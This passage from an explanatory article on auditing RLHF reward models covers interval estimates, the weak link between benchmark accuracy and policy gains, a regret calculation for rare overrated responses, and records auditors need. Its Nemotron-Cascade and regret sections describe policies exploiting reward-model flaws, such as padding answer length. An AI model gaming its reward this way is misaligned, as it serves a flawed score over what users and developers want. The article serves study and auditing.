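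An auditor also needs to know how precise a single run was. Berrada and colleagues estimate this by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. Their approximate 95% intervals contained the true error of the estimate 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. This method has no theoretical guarantee, because each active choice can depend on earlier ones. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove that their own intervals are valid as the number of labels grows.

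All these methods reduce the work needed to measure an average, but they don't make that average a good predictor of what happens when a policy is trained against the reward model.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Developers often compare reward models on public benchmarks, which test whether a model picks the response known to be better. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the best reward models, higher scores on one such benchmark, RewardBench, were associated with worse results after RLHF. More recent studies mostly find a weak positive relationship.

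Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ran one of the more direct tests of whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how much a policy improves. They trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, repeating every run three times, and used another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4, and negative in some settings. They measured accuracy on the same prompts that the policies trained on, so a mismatch between benchmark and training prompts can't fully explain the weak correlation. The results were similar with RewardBench 2, the benchmark that Melikidze and colleagues used.

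*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. Their accuracy on three benchmarks correlated at 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 with the quality of the trained policies. On one of these benchmarks, all the models scored between 73% and 76%, which makes a strong correlation hard to find. But on the same benchmark, a score that combined accuracy with the soundness of the model's reasons correlated at 0.95 with policy quality. A reward model can pick the right response for a bad reason, such as its length, and that reason may fail on the responses a policy learns to write.

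*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested three benchmarks of how well reward models fit individual users. The benchmarks' rank correlations with results after PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37. These are all multiples of 1/35 after rounding, which suggests that the study ranked only six reward models. With so few, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily be chance.

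How well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness also depends on how developers use the model. In best-of-N sampling, they generate several responses and keep the one the reward model scores highest. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that some reward models did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N sampling but lagged behind in PPO. These were built from a different language model than the policy or trained on a different range of prompts. Among six reward models without either mismatch, benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but the trained policies' average scores ranged only from 59.5 to 60.4. Once a reward model was good enough and suited to the policy, a better benchmark score seems to have mattered little.

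*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training models to reason, found that benchmark scores reflected the quality of reward models overall, but that a higher score didn't necessarily lead to a better policy. How easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. Policies trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their reward by writing longer answers, while length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. An auditor can check for this with little effort by plotting length against reward during training.

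Benchmarks and a project's own audit set can help developers reject very poor reward models, but they are a weak basis for choosing among good ones. If two selection rules produce reward models that differ by a percentage point or two in accuracy, the only convincing way to compare them is to train a policy against each reward model and have people judge the policies' outputs.

### Why low average error isn't enough

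Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but Shang and colleagues show that some errors are nearly harmless when a policy is trained on the reward model. If the reward model wrongly ranks one bad response above another but scores both below the policy's current average, training generally makes both less likely.

Some reward model errors even help the policy learn. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the policy initially writes the mediocre response much more often than the best one, training first favors the mediocre response and can stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, training moves directly toward the best one. Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore rankings that are probably harmless, which usually improved its correlation with the policy's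 gains, though not beyond 0.4.

Other errors are rare enough to leave the average almost unchanged but still ruin the policy. Regret measures the damage as the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best one available. Suppose a bad kind of response makes up a share p of the reference policy's output. Its true reward is 5 points below that of everything else, but the reward model scores it Δ points above everything else and makes no other errors. The average error on the reference policy's responses is p · (Δ + 5). Under the policy that maximises the usual objective, the bad responses' share becomes

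p · exp(Δ/β) / ( 1 − p + p · exp(Δ/β) )

If Δ equals β · log(1/p), this share is about one half, however small p is. The table uses β = 0.5.

| Share before training | Overrating, Δ | Average error before training | Share after training | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 0.07 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 | 0.008 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 0.00001 | 50% | 2.5 |

The average error can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero without reducing the regret. In the middle row, only about 0.2% of random pairs contain exactly one bad response, so the reward model could rank about 99.8% of pairs correctly and still produce a policy much worse than the initial one.

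The last row is probably too pessimistic for real training. The formula describes the policy at the end of a perfect optimisation, while a real policy learns from the responses it samples. A run that samples 16 responses to each of 30,000 prompts produces 480,000 responses. About 480 of them would be bad at a starting rate of 1 in 1,000, but probably one or none at a rate of 1 in a million. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy with a single prompt, that errors on sufficiently improbable responses have a negligible effect over a fixed period of training. But how improbable the responses must be depends exponentially on the length of that period, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a longer one.

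An audit result is therefore valid only for a certain amount of optimisation. A reward model that is good enough for choosing the best of four responses, or for a short run with a large β, may not be good enough for a long run with a small β. Developers who increase the optimisation should sample the new policy's responses and audit the reward model again. Capping the scores also helps because it limits Δ, and therefore how much any one error can be amplified.

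### Records an auditor needs

Hamilton and Tawn developed a correction for adaptive comparative judgement that simulates the pairing process many times and measures how much it distorts the scores. They couldn't apply it to the 150 essays because the details of the pairing algorithm were no longer available. An auditor of a reward model will have the same difficulty unless developers save the details of how they select comparisons while collecting labels.

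- The pool in each round, including the prompts and responses that nobody labelled. Without these, an auditor can't sample what the rule passed over or work out how the selected set differs from the pool.
- Each selected comparison's probability of selection at the moment of choice. Scores change after every update, and labelled items leave the pool, so developers often can't reconstruct this later. If the rule always took the top pair, the record should say so, since that rules out weighting.
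- The versions of the reward model and policy behind each choice, with the rule's settings and random seeds. These let an auditor rerun the selection, or trace a group of bad choices to one faulty version.
- The rater for each comparison, with the time, the order in which the pairs appeared and the instructions. With these, an auditor can check whether answers became careless during a long run of near ties, or whether one group of raters judged most of the contested pairs.

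The audit labels need the same records, plus a note of every decision they have influenced. The assignment of raters matters particularly, because if the people who supplied the training labels also label the audit set, and none of them checks citations, the audit will not reveal that the reward model has the same fault. Developers should pay for slower, more expert judgements on a sample of the pairs, even if this makes the audit set smaller.
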